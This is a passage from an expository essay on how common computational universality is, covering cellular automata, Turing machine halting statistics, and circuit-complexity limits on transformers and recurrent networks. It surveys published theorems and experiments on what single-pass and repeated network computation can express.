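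The real $p$ is far smaller. Theyssier's universal captive automata have neighbourhoods of 15 cells, which can be reduced to 11. The smallest intrinsically universal automaton with three-cell neighbourhoods listed in *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata* (Ollinger, 2009) has four states, and Theyssier's construction turns it into a captive one with nine. A nine-state table for 15 cells has about $2 \times 10^{14}$ entries, and a copy has to match all of them. For this automaton, the general lower bound on $p$ in *On Local Symmetries and Universality in Cellular Automata* (Boyer and Theyssier, 2009) is 1 divided by a number with about 200 trillion digits. The argument guarantees very little until $k$ is comparable to $1/p$. The proof is therefore irrelevant to any rule that would fit in a computer, though captive rules may well become universal at much smaller sizes by routes it doesn't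 cover.

The same reasoning covers any property that a whole automaton inherits from its parts. If one captive automaton has such a property, almost all do. For properties that pass from the whole to the parts, such as being reversible, if one captive automaton lacks the property, almost all lack it. The density of captive automata with either kind of property is therefore always 0 or 1, which is called a zero-one law.

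Theyssier also proved that, for large enough neighbourhoods, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a captive automaton is intrinsically universal, even though almost all large captive automata are.

### Rules that only add up their neighbours

Boyer and Theyssier extended the result to families of automata that researchers use more often. In a totalistic automaton, a cell's new state depends only on the sum of the states in its neighbourhood, including its own. In an outer-totalistic one, it depends on the cell's own state and the sum of its neighbours' states. The Game of Life is outer-totalistic, since a cell's next state depends on whether it is alive and how many live neighbours it has.

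Here the number of states stays fixed and the neighbourhood grows. The proof again relies on a growing number of independent chances, which now come from different ways of padding the space between simulated cells. A wide neighbourhood has room for padding made from two marker states. Padding with 3 of one marker and 97 of the other gives different sums from padding with 4 and 96, so the two mixtures use different entries of the table. The number of usable mixtures grows in proportion to the neighbourhood, while each mixture's probability of working stays above a fixed minimum, so the probability that they all fail goes to zero.

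Boyer and Theyssier's theorem doesn't show that most rules resembling the Game of Life are universal. They proved it for one-dimensional automata and left higher dimensions to future work. The proof also needs spare states as markers, so it doesn't cover two-state rules such as the Game of Life, which has a neighbourhood of only nine cells.

It also matters which quantity grows. This was the position in 2009:

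| Family | More states, same neighbourhood | Wider neighbourhood, same states |
|---|---|---|
| Captive | Almost all universal | Unknown |
| Totalistic and outer-totalistic | Unknown | Almost all universal |
| All automata | Unknown | Unknown |

### Automata without restrictions

Boyer and Theyssier wrote that they had "no result (and no intuition)" for the set of all cellular automata. In a captive automaton, cells that all start within any subset of the states stay within it, so each subset gives a smaller automaton. The captive proof fails for unrestricted automata because, as Theyssier also proved, almost none of them has such a subset containing two or more states but not all.

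An automaton with 100 states and three-cell neighbourhoods shows why. A pair of states is closed only if all eight table entries for neighbourhoods made of those states give a state in the pair. Each entry does so with probability 2/100, so all eight do with probability $2.6 \times 10^{-14}$. There are 4,950 pairs, so the chance that any of them is closed is at most about one in eight billion. Larger sets have far more entries to satisfy, and Theyssier showed that the total probability over pairs and all larger proper subsets goes to zero as the number of states grows.

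The zero-one law also fails. A state is quiescent if a row filled with it never changes. In an automaton with $n$ states, any given state is quiescent with probability $1/n$. As $n$ grows, the share of automata with no quiescent state tends to $1/e$, so about 63% have at least one. The density of this property is therefore neither 0 nor 1, even though an automaton has a quiescent state whenever a part of it does.

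None of this shows that unrestricted automata are rarely universal. Intrinsic universality allows grouping cells into blocks and skipping steps, and an automaton could have rich structure at that scale even if it has none among its single cells. Theyssier thought the answer depended on how automata acquire such structure. In 2025, Cotler and colleagues still described the universality of "generic" automata as a belief within the field.

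In *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality* (2015), Riedel and Zenil used a computer to search the elementary rules and a larger family of 65,536 two-state rules. They tried every way of writing single cells as short blocks and recorded which rules could then imitate which others. Rule 94, for example, imitates Rule 90 if one writes every cell twice and looks only at every second step. The longer the blocks were, the more rules the average rule could imitate, which Riedel and Zenil took as statistical evidence that intrinsic universality is pervasive.

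I wouldn't extrapolate this trend to universality, because a rule can imitate a growing list of simple rules without ever being able to imitate a complicated one. Rule 90 is itself very simple. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0.

### Most elementary rules fall short

Meunier (2014) proved in *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata* that at least 55 of the 88 distinct elementary rules are not intrinsically universal, which means that no block size lets any of them simulate all one-dimensional cellular automata.

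The method is to measure how much information has to cross the row. Suppose Alice knows the left part of the starting row and Bob knows the right part, and they want to predict the centre cell after $n$ steps. For an intrinsically universal rule, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to $n$. If the number grows more slowly than that, the rule is not intrinsically universal.

For Rule 90, Alice needs to send Bob only one bit. The centre cell after $n$ steps is 1 exactly when an odd number of certain starting cells were 1, so she just tells him whether her count of those cells is odd or even. Under Rule 132, a 0 never changes and a run of 1s shrinks from both ends, so Alice only needs to send the length of the run that reaches her edge, which takes at most 20 bits for a million steps. Where Meunier found no way to predict the centre cell with little communication, it sometimes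 worked to ask instead whether a change to a repeating background will keep spreading forever.

So at most 33 of the 88 rules, or 37.5%, are intrinsically universal. The true number must be lower, since Meunier's list of 33 open cases includes Rule 204, which never changes any cell. It could be zero, because nobody had shown any elementary rule to be intrinsically universal when Riedel and Zenil wrote. Rule 110 is the obvious candidate, but Ollinger reports that the glider collisions in Cook's proof can't be used to prove this stronger property.

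These numbers are only weak evidence against Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is about systems that are not obviously simple. Many of the 55 rules are obviously simple, because after a step or two they go blank, stop changing or just shift the row sideways. Rule 90 is harder to judge by eye, because its output from a random start looks like noise.

### Turing machines that fall off the tape

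Counting Turing machines can make universality look much less common. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) studies machines with two symbols, $n$ ordinary states and a separate halt state. The head starts at the left end of a tape that is infinite to the right. If the head tries to move left from the first square, it falls off and the computation stops without a result.

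If such a machine's table is filled in at random, the head has about a one-half chance of falling off on its first move, because the first instruction is as likely to be "left" as "right". If the head survives and the machine enters a new state, none of that state's instructions have been used yet, so the next move is also equally likely to be left or right. As long as no state repeats, the head follows a random walk, and George Pólya proved that a random walk starting beside an edge eventually falls off it with probability 1.

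If a machine repeats a state before it falls off the tape, it might settle into a pattern that keeps it on. But a machine with enough states is unlikely to repeat one that early. About 99% of random walks fall off within roughly 6,400 steps, and a machine with ten billion states has about a 0.2% chance of repeating a state in that time. As the number of states grows, the share of machines that fall off before repeating a state approaches 100%.

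This gives a method that solves the halting problem for almost all of these machines. The method runs a machine for at most $n$ steps. If the machine halts or falls off the tape before repeating a state, the method reports that outcome. Otherwise it gives no answer. The halting problem is still undecidable in general, but the share of machines for which the method gives no answer approaches zero as $n$ grows.

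The theorem concerns one fixed input at a time, so it doesn't directly measure how many machines are universal. But if inputs are numbers written as strings of 1s, almost every machine falls off the tape after reading some limited number of 1s, and does the same on every longer string. Such a machine gives results for only finitely many inputs, so it can't be universal with this encoding. The theorem doesn't rule out universality with other encodings.

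Hamkins and Miasnikov were unhappy with how much their argument depends on the left end of the tape. If falling off counted as halting, almost every program would halt instead of almost none. The argument fails completely on a tape that is endless in both directions, because there is no end to fall off. *Generic case completeness* (2016) lists the two-way version as an open problem. The only easy result for two-way tapes is that about 13.5% of programs never halt, because they have no instruction leading to the halt state.

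### The same power, counted differently

Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that such counts can depend on how a program is defined. We could treat a text with a syntax error as an invalid C++ program or as a valid one that does nothing, and the choice makes no practical difference. But if we treat it as valid, almost every C++ program does nothing, because far more texts contain syntax errors than don't.

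The problem also affects languages with no such defects. *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) compares Church's lambda calculus with combinatory logic, a similar language that has no variables but can compute exactly the same functions. Almost all large lambda-calculus programs stop however one runs them, while almost all large combinatory-logic programs can run forever. This is because any given fragment, including one that loops forever, appears in almost every large combinatory-logic program, whereas any given self-contained fragment appears in almost no large lambda-calculus program. Translating between the languages preserves what a program does but can greatly change its length, so a typical program in one language becomes a very unusual one in the other.

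One might try to avoid this by allowing only efficient languages. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) considers languages in which the shortest program for any result is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. One way to build such a language is to start each program with a header that identifies the language of the rest. If a language has a 20-bit header, about one program in a million is written in it, however long the programs get.

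For these efficient languages, the Hamkins and Miasnikov result does not hold. Every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer on some share of programs, and that share does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer. The share of programs that halt also does not converge, so the overall fraction that halts is undefined.

### Fast but bounded, or unbounded but slow

The count also depends on the kind of universality. Theyssier (2021), in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, separates two questions about an automaton. One is how hard it is to predict a given number of steps ahead, which tests for efficient computation. The other is whether one can predict if a cell will ever reach a certain state, which tests for unbounded computation. Rule 110 is as hard as possible on both, but showing this took two proofs, because Cook's construction settled only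 the second. Other automata are hard on one and easy on the other.

In a freezing cellular automaton, the states are ordered and a cell can only move down the order, so with five states a cell changes at most four times. In one dimension, this makes it comparatively easy to predict the result of a given number of steps. But there is a one-dimensional freezing automaton whose long-run behaviour is as hard to predict as the halting problem is to solve. It can carry out computations of any length, but not efficiently if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.

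In Theyssier's opposite example, a head sweeps back and forth across a finite zone of cells, and each rightward sweep carries out one step of some powerful automaton. The zone loses a cell each time the head turns round at an edge, so every finite zone eventually disappears. Until then, the simulation is efficient, with only a quadratic slowdown. Predicting this automaton over a given number of steps can therefore be as hard as predicting Rule 110, but its long-run behaviour is easy to work out.

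Similarly, a two-dimensional automaton is intrinsically universal if one can build logic circuits inside it whose gates can be used repeatedly. If each gate works only once, the automaton can still be hard to predict in the short term, but it need not be intrinsically universal.

The definitions of universality don't rank neatly from weak to strong. Theyssier describes a cellular automaton that can simulate every other one but fails the definition by Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel, in which a finite automaton monitors the system. Theyssier's automaton fails because its extra states allow so many possible histories that questions about what the monitor could register become easy to answer.

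We can't say how common universality is until we specify the class of programs, how to count them, and which kind of universality we mean. For randomly initialised neural networks, that means specifying the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights, and whether the network runs for a single pass or can keep running.

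## What can a network compute in a single pass?

A single forward pass can't be universal, whatever the weights, because every pass ends after the same number of layers, and a universal system must be able to run for as long as its program requires. Theorists have compared transformers with Boolean circuits and worked out much of what a single pass can and can't compute.

### A fixed number of rounds

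Each layer of a transformer processes every position in the text at once. A model with 32 layers therefore does its arithmetic in 32 rounds whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million, although the longer prompt needs far more arithmetic in each round. In an ordinary program, by contrast, a loop over a list runs more times when the list is longer.

This design lets chips with thousands of processors train transformers quickly. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the same parallelism limits what a transformer can compute in a single pass, and that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. They add that these limits might help learning by narrowing the range of functions that training can produce, though they have no evidence for this.

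### Circuit classes

A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops. Bits go in at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to running time if all the gates work in parallel.

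Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. These are the classes that matter most for transformers:

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs |
| TC0 | Fixed | The same, plus threshold gates |
| NC1 | Proportional to $\log n$ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs |

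In each class, the size must stay below some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some chosen number $k$ of its inputs are 1. A majority vote is the case where $k$ is just over half the number of inputs.

Parity, which is whether an odd number of the input bits are 1, shows what threshold gates add. Let $t_j$ be 1 if at least $j$ of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If three bits out of five are 1, then $t_1$ to $t_5$ are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the alternating sum $t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + t_5$ is 1. The sum is always 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. One layer of threshold gates can compute all the $t_j$, and one more gate can test the sum, so parity is in TC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0.

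TC0 lies inside NC1 because two-input gates can count $n$ bits in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$. Most theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger, but apparently no one had proved it by late November 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results from an unreleased OpenAI model up to 7 October, contains no proof either way. Aaronson's 25 November post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), describes a run of AI proofs of lower bounds that complexity theorists had hardly expected to see, including an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It doesn't mention TC0 or NC1, but at this pace the question may be settled soon.

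If the circuits for different input lengths could be completely unrelated, a circuit family could solve undecidable problems, because the circuit for length $n$ could be built to output whether Turing machine number $n$ halts. Theorists therefore often require a single efficient procedure that constructs the circuit for any given $n$, and they call such a family uniform.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

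Merrill and Sabharwal proved that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer whose numbers have at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. Writing down a position in the text takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens. At this precision, the numbers at one position can identify a few other positions but can't store the whole text.

The proof deals first with the steps that involve only one or two positions, such as scoring how relevant one token is to another. The input to such a step has about $c \log n$ bits, so there are only

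$$2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$$

possible inputs. A circuit can contain the complete table of answers, with one AND gate to recognise each row and one OR gate for each bit of the output. With 1,000 tokens and $c = 2$, the table has a million rows. That makes for a large circuit but still a polynomial one, and its depth is only three however complicated the function is.

The remaining step is the attention sum, which adds contributions from all $n$ positions. A table for this sum would be far too big, but threshold gates can add $n$ numbers of this length in some fixed depth $d_\oplus$, with rounding much like a computer's.

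Each layer of the transformer then needs three tables and two sums: a table for the scores, a sum to normalise them, a table to apply them as weights, a sum of the weighted contributions, and a table to combine everything. The first table of all turns tokens into numbers. The circuit for a transformer with $d$ layers therefore has depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

For 32 layers, the circuit's depth is $291 + 64 d_\oplus$, regardless of the number of tokens $n$. To show that the circuit family is uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal describe a Turing machine that prints the circuit while keeping only a few counters in memory.

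Changing the weights changes only the contents of the tables, not the depth of the circuit, so the bound holds for any fixed-depth transformer, whatever the training method or dataset. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the bound to transformers whose width grows as any fixed power of $n$.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, largely ruled out the possibility that more precise numbers would let transformers escape this limit. The possibility arises because a number with unlimited digits could hold the entire text. Real transformers use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend exponentially on the scores. Theorists often study a simpler version, average-hard attention, which takes the plain average of the highest-scoring positions. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth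 Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) had already placed an approximate version of average-hard attention in uniform TC0. Chiang proved the same result without rounding, for transformers with rational weights and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step).

In Chiang's proof, each layer can make the numbers at most about $n$ times longer, so after $L$ layers their length is at most polynomial in $n$. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length. For softmax attention, Chiang allowed any polynomial number of bits and calculated the exponentials from the first terms of a series. A softmax transformer with exact arithmetic might still exceed the bound, but only if the gap between its "yes" and "no" outputs shrank faster than $2^{-n^k}$ for every $k$, which would make it too small for any hardware to detect.

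### What the bound rules out

Some consequences don't depend on any conjecture. The permanent of a matrix is similar to the determinant. To compute it, one takes every way of picking one entry from each row with no two in the same column, multiplies the entries in each pick, and adds up the products. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent if they are uniform in the strict sense that Chiang uses. So no transformer of the kinds Chiang covers can compute the permanent of matrices of every size in one pass.

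Most of the other consequences assume that TC0 is smaller than some class that contains it. If it is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, then no fixed-depth transformer can decide in one pass whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given sentence. One layer can calculate a single step of Rule 110, because each new cell depends on only three old ones. But Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so under the same assumption, no fixed stack of layers can compute the row $n$ steps after a starting row for every $n$.

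Within these limits, a single pass can still be programmable. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper describes a transformer with $2d$ layers that takes a written description of any threshold circuit of depth $d$, together with an input, and outputs the circuit's answer. Two layers handle each level of the circuit. The first looks up, for each connection in the description, the value of the gate it comes from. The second averages the values on each gate's connections and compares the result with the gate's threshold. Like Turing's universal machine, the transformer takes its program as data, but its running time is capped, so it can only run programs of depth $d$ or less.

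### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to read a list of $n$ swaps and give the cups' final order. Swapping places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE, then BCADE, then CBADE. If both swaps of places 1 and 2 come first, the result is ACBDE instead. The result depends on the order of the swaps, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough.

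A person would probably follow the swaps one at a time. Many people working in parallel could finish faster, because each can combine two consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement without knowing where the cups were beforehand. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one. A million swaps take 20 rounds. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so each combination is a lookup in a small table, and the problem is in NC1.

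David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this kind of problem is also complete for NC1, which means that a very simple procedure can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. The translation builds logic gates out of shuffles. An AND gate, for example, uses two rearrangements, P and Q, in the sequence P, Q, P reversed, Q reversed. Without P and its reversal, Q and its reversal cancel and every cup ends up where it started, and the same happens without Q and its reversal. For a suitable choice of P and Q, the full sequence does change the order, so the order changes only if both are present.

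With five cups, one can choose P and Q so that the combined shuffle has the same type as P and Q. It can then form part of another gate, and so on to any depth. With four cups or fewer, the nested shuffles eventually cancel out. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

So if some fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps in one pass, TC0 and NC1 would be equal. If somebody proved them equal, this argument against transformers would fail. Chiang points out that the same reasoning applies to all regular languages, the problems that a device with a small fixed memory can solve by reading the input once from left to right. Each is either complete for NC1, like the cup problem, or solvable by an average-hard transformer with suitable information about positions.

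### Why parity is easier to express than to learn

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, belongs to the easy group. Each 1 flips the answer, but the order of the flips doesn't matter, so counting them is enough. Some fixed-depth transformer can do this for inputs of every length, but training may not find it.

London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. Networks trained only on the final answer did no better than chance at any length. They then added intermediate answers as hints. In a standard language model, each position can use only the positions before it. A network with that restriction, given the running parity after each bit as hints, had fallen to chance by 100 bits. A network without the restriction, given the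 threshold values $t_1$ to $t_n$, stayed close to perfect until the strings reached 200 bits. The restricted network did better still when it was given the threshold values as hints and $n$ blank tokens after the input.

These results are a good reason not to assume that training will find suitable weights just because they have been proven to exist. They don't show that networks can never learn parity, because the networks tested were very small and the results are averages of three runs.

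### Letting the depth grow

The method of combining swaps in pairs suggests that adding layers would let a network compute more in a single pass. The number of layers has to grow with the input, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its length.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves this for every regular language. For any such language, there is a transformer with one fixed set of weights that repeats a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, runs nine final layers, and gives the right answer at every length. If each layer can have its own weights and the design can vary with the length,

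$$4 \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough. By this formula, a network with 32 layers can track the cups through 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers can manage 262,144. (The paper gives 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.)

The second problem in the paper is graph connectivity, which is whether a route exists between two points in a network of links. The transformer starts with a table of which points are directly linked. A route of at most two links exists from $i$ to $j$ if there is a direct link, or if some point $k$ has a link from $i$ and a link to $j$. Checking every pair this way produces a new table, and repeating the check on that table finds routes of up to four links, then eight, and so on. The construction takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points. It also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as workspace,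 which is about two million for 128 points, so the number of tokens is likely to limit the size of the network long before the number of layers does.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds networks like these. Their task was similar to the one with the cups. The input is a list of rearrangements of five items, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network must give the combined rearrangement after each entry in the list. They trained transformers on 100 million lists of length up to 1,024. In one series they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and in the other they varied the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of 6. For each network they recorded $n^*$, the furthest point in the list at which accuracy was still at least 95%, and they kept the best run for each size.

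For depth $d$ and width $w$, the fitted lines were

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n^* - 15.8, \qquad n^* = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7,$$

with $r^2$ of 0.93 and 0.98. About five extra layers doubled the length a network could handle, while doubling the width added only about seven items. On the first line, 12 layers are enough for about 55 items and 24 layers for about 310. On the second, a six-layer network would need a width of more than $10^{14}$ to reach 310. That is a huge extrapolation from four widths, but the contrast between depth and width fits the theory well.

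The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is also close to the 4 in the formula for layers with separate weights. At these lengths, the trained networks needed fewer layers than the hand-built ones. For 64 items, the line gives 13 layers and the formula gives 29.

The conditions were favourable, since the networks had a correct answer to learn from at every position. They were also small and trained only on this task, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how many steps a large language model can carry out without writing them down.

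Logarithmic depth probably isn't enough for everything either. A network with that depth still couldn't predict Rule 110 unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution.

### Filler tokens and loops

An ordinary transformer may be much less powerful than the TC0 upper bound allows. Attention compares pairs of positions, so each attention head can make about a million comparisons on a text of 1,000 tokens. A problem in TC0 might need a billion parallel operations on a text of the same length.

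Appending filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to the input gives a network more room to compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth average-hard transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. London and Kanade proved a matching result for softmax attention. In their construction, each filler token stands for a gate or a wire of the simulated circuit, and the numbers that mark the token's position encode how that gate or wire is connected. Two layers of the transformer then compute one level of the circuit, much as in the programmable transformer above.

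Filler tokens add parallel work but no extra rounds. Looping the network, or running the same block of layers several times within a pass, adds rounds. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that with filler tokens and about $(\log n)^d$ loops, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the version of TC0 in which depth may grow like $(\log n)^d$.

These results used different idealised transformers, and it wasn't clear which of the differences mattered. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that the type of attention and the width make no difference, as long as each position has room for at least about $\log n$ bits in total. Precision and depth do matter:

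| With polynomially many filler tokens | Constant precision | Precision growing with $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | AC0 | TC0 |
| About $\log n$ loops | AC1 | TC1 |
| About $(\log n)^d$ loops | AC$^d$ | TC$^d$ |

Raising the precision beyond $\log n$ does not let the network compute anything more. Most of these results allow a different network for each input length, as long as a simple procedure constructs them all. A real model is more constrained because it has one set of weights for all lengths.

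Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, so the constant-precision column, taken literally, means that a fixed-depth model can't even compute parity at every input length. However, 20 bits are enough to number a million positions, so the difference between constant and logarithmic precision may not matter much at the lengths people use. The result also depends on how the arithmetic treats numbers that get too large. London and Kanade assume that such a number stays at the maximum. If it wrapped around to the bottom of the range instead, the network could do some counting that AC0 circuits can't.

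Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers of reasonable size can't solve all the problems in AC0 or TC0 without filler tokens. London and Kanade proved this for constant precision, but only for families that can use an unrelated network for each input length.

In practice, filler tokens have had mixed results. London and Kanade report that one group improved a model's scores on mathematical and common-sense questions by training it from the start with up to 50 filler tokens. When another group replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, without any such training, its performance got worse. The theory may require far more filler tokens than input tokens, and models seem to need special training to use them.

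### What happens at a fixed length

All these limits concern what happens as inputs grow. At any fixed length, a large enough network can store an answer for every input. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't give a length at which a particular model must start to fail, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

There are ten ways to swap two of five cups, so a lookup table for five swaps has 100,000 rows and one for 20 swaps has $10^{20}$. But a network with enough layers can look up short stretches of swaps and combine the results. By the formula above, 80 layers are enough for hundreds of thousands of swaps. If an 80-layer model fails after 50 swaps, the cause is what it has learned, or perhaps its width or precision, rather than a lack of layers.

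The impossibility results also concern exact answers on every input. They don't by themselves rule out a network that is right on most of the inputs it receives, although for some problems theorists have proved that even approximate answers are hard to compute. The results apply only to a single pass, not to a model that reads its own earlier output, as in a chain of thought.

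## What changes when a network runs its computation repeatedly?

A single pass can't be universal because it always stops after the same number of layers. Running the network repeatedly removes that limit, but a universal computer also needs memory that can grow. Theorists have proved that several kinds of network are universal when run repeatedly, and the proofs differ mainly in where the memory is stored: in the digits of a number, in extra neurons, or in the text that a language model writes and then reads.

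### A stack inside one number

A recurrent network runs the same layer repeatedly and feeds the layer's outputs back in as inputs. If $x(t)$ is the list of the neurons' values at step $t$, then

$$x(t+1) = \sigma(Wx(t) + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fixed weights. The function $\sigma$ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, turns negative numbers into 0 and turns numbers above 1 into 1. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a network of this kind with a fixed number of neurons can simulate a universal Turing machine.

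Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape into two stacks, one for each side of the head. They keep each stack in a single neuron, as a fraction in base 4 with the top of the stack first. A bit 0 becomes the digit 1, and a bit 1 becomes the digit 3. The stack 1011 is therefore

$$q = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} + \frac{3}{256} \approx 0.871.$$

An empty stack is 0. Each stack operation is then simple arithmetic:

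| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the stack isn't empty | $\sigma(4q)$ | 1 |
| Read the top bit | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ | $\sigma(1.484) = 1$ |
| Pop the top bit $b$ | $4q - 2b - 1$ | 0.484, the code for 011 |
| Push a bit $b$ | $q/4 + b/2 + 1/4$ | 0.468 for $b = 0$, the code for 01011 |

The base 4 code keeps a gap between stacks with different top bits, however tall the stacks are. A top bit of 0 puts the value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a top bit of 1 puts it at 3/4 or above. Ordinary binary fractions have no such gap. The stacks 1000 and 0111 have different top bits, but their values are 0.5 and 0.4375, and taller stacks of the same kind get arbitrarily close. No network with fixed weights could read the top bit correctly for all of them.

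The network must also decide when to pop and when to leave a stack alone. The obvious way is to multiply by a control signal $c$ that is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave", but these neurons can only add. Siegelmann and Sontag got round this by using the cut-off at 0:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(\sigma(4q - 2b + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)\big).$$

If $c = 1$, the first inner term is the popped stack and the second is 0. If $c = 0$, the first is 0 and the second is the old stack.

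Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network needs at most 1,058 neurons and takes about four steps for each step of the machine it simulates. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung and Siegelmann (2021) reduced the number of neurons to 40 by simulating a six-state, four-symbol universal machine by Neary and Woods. That machine needs time proportional to $T^6$ to simulate $T$ steps of another machine.

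Universality makes some questions about these networks undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given neuron will ever reach 0. If the neurons could output only 0 or 1, an algorithm could determine this, because the network would have finitely many states.

All of this depends on unlimited precision. Each bit on the stack takes up two binary digits. A double-precision number, the most precise kind in everyday computing, has 53 significant binary digits, so it holds about 26 bits of tape. Pushing more bits rounds off the bottom of the stack, so the machine loses the part of the tape farthest from its head. The number of digits the proof needs is finite at any moment, but it grows in proportion to the number of symbols on the tape. Siegelmann and Sontag used rational weights. With arbitrary real weights, a network could compute functions that no Turing machine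 can, because a single weight could contain an infinite table of answers.

### Recurrent networks with ordinary numbers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) pointed out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that the recurrent networks people train differ from Siegelmann and Sontag's in two ways. First, trained networks use numbers with a fixed number of digits, often 32 bits, of which 24 are significant. This leaves room for 12 zeros on the stack (Weiss and colleagues put it at roughly 15). Second, trained networks usually take one step per input symbol and then have to answer, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's network reads its input and then runs for as long as it needs.

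A simple recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that these networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

Some other designs can do a little more because they can count. The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, can add 1 to a stored value or subtract 1 from it. The GRU, a similar design, can't count this way because it blends its old value with a new one between −1 and 1, so the result stays in that range. Counting needs much less precision than a stack does. A 32-bit floating-point number can count to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, before adding 1 stops having any effect. An LSTM still isn't universal, even with unlimited time. Minsky's two-counter machine needs exponentially large numbers, and a counter that stops at $2^{24}$ can represent at most 24 bits of tape.

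Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, using training strings with up to 100 of each. The LSTM learned to count and was right up to 256 of each. It failed on longer strings because small errors in its count added up. A trained network might, for example, add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b. The GRU was already accepting strings with one b too many at 39 a's.

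Chung and Siegelmann restored universality by letting the number of neurons grow. Their network keeps the symbols nearest the head in its own neurons and puts the rest in two stacks of extra neurons, each holding a few symbols. For example, if a neuron can hold three symbols and eight lie to the left of the head, the network keeps the nearest two, and two extra neurons hold three each. When the network runs out of symbols on one side, it takes back the top neuron from that stack, and when it has too many, it adds a new neuron to the stack. The second neuron down can't change for at least six steps of the machine, so most of the memory stays the same for several steps at a time.

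This network has 54 neurons plus the two stacks, and every value in it fits in a fixed number of digits. With a fixed number of extra neurons in place of the stacks, it could simulate only machines with a bounded tape. Chung and Siegelmann list three places to put an unbounded tape: in the precision of a few neurons, in an unlimited number of neurons, or in a separate memory that grows.

### Writing the computation down

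A language model's memory grows as it writes, because each pass can read all the tokens written so far. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate tokens before it answers, and these tokens can serve as a Turing machine's tape.

The model could copy out the whole tape after every step, but that would take as many tokens per step as the tape has squares. Most of the proofs use a log instead, with one token for each step of the Turing machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Here is such a log for a machine that starts on square 1, leaving out the states:

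| Step | Symbol written | Move | Square (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | right | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | left | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | right | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | left | 3 |

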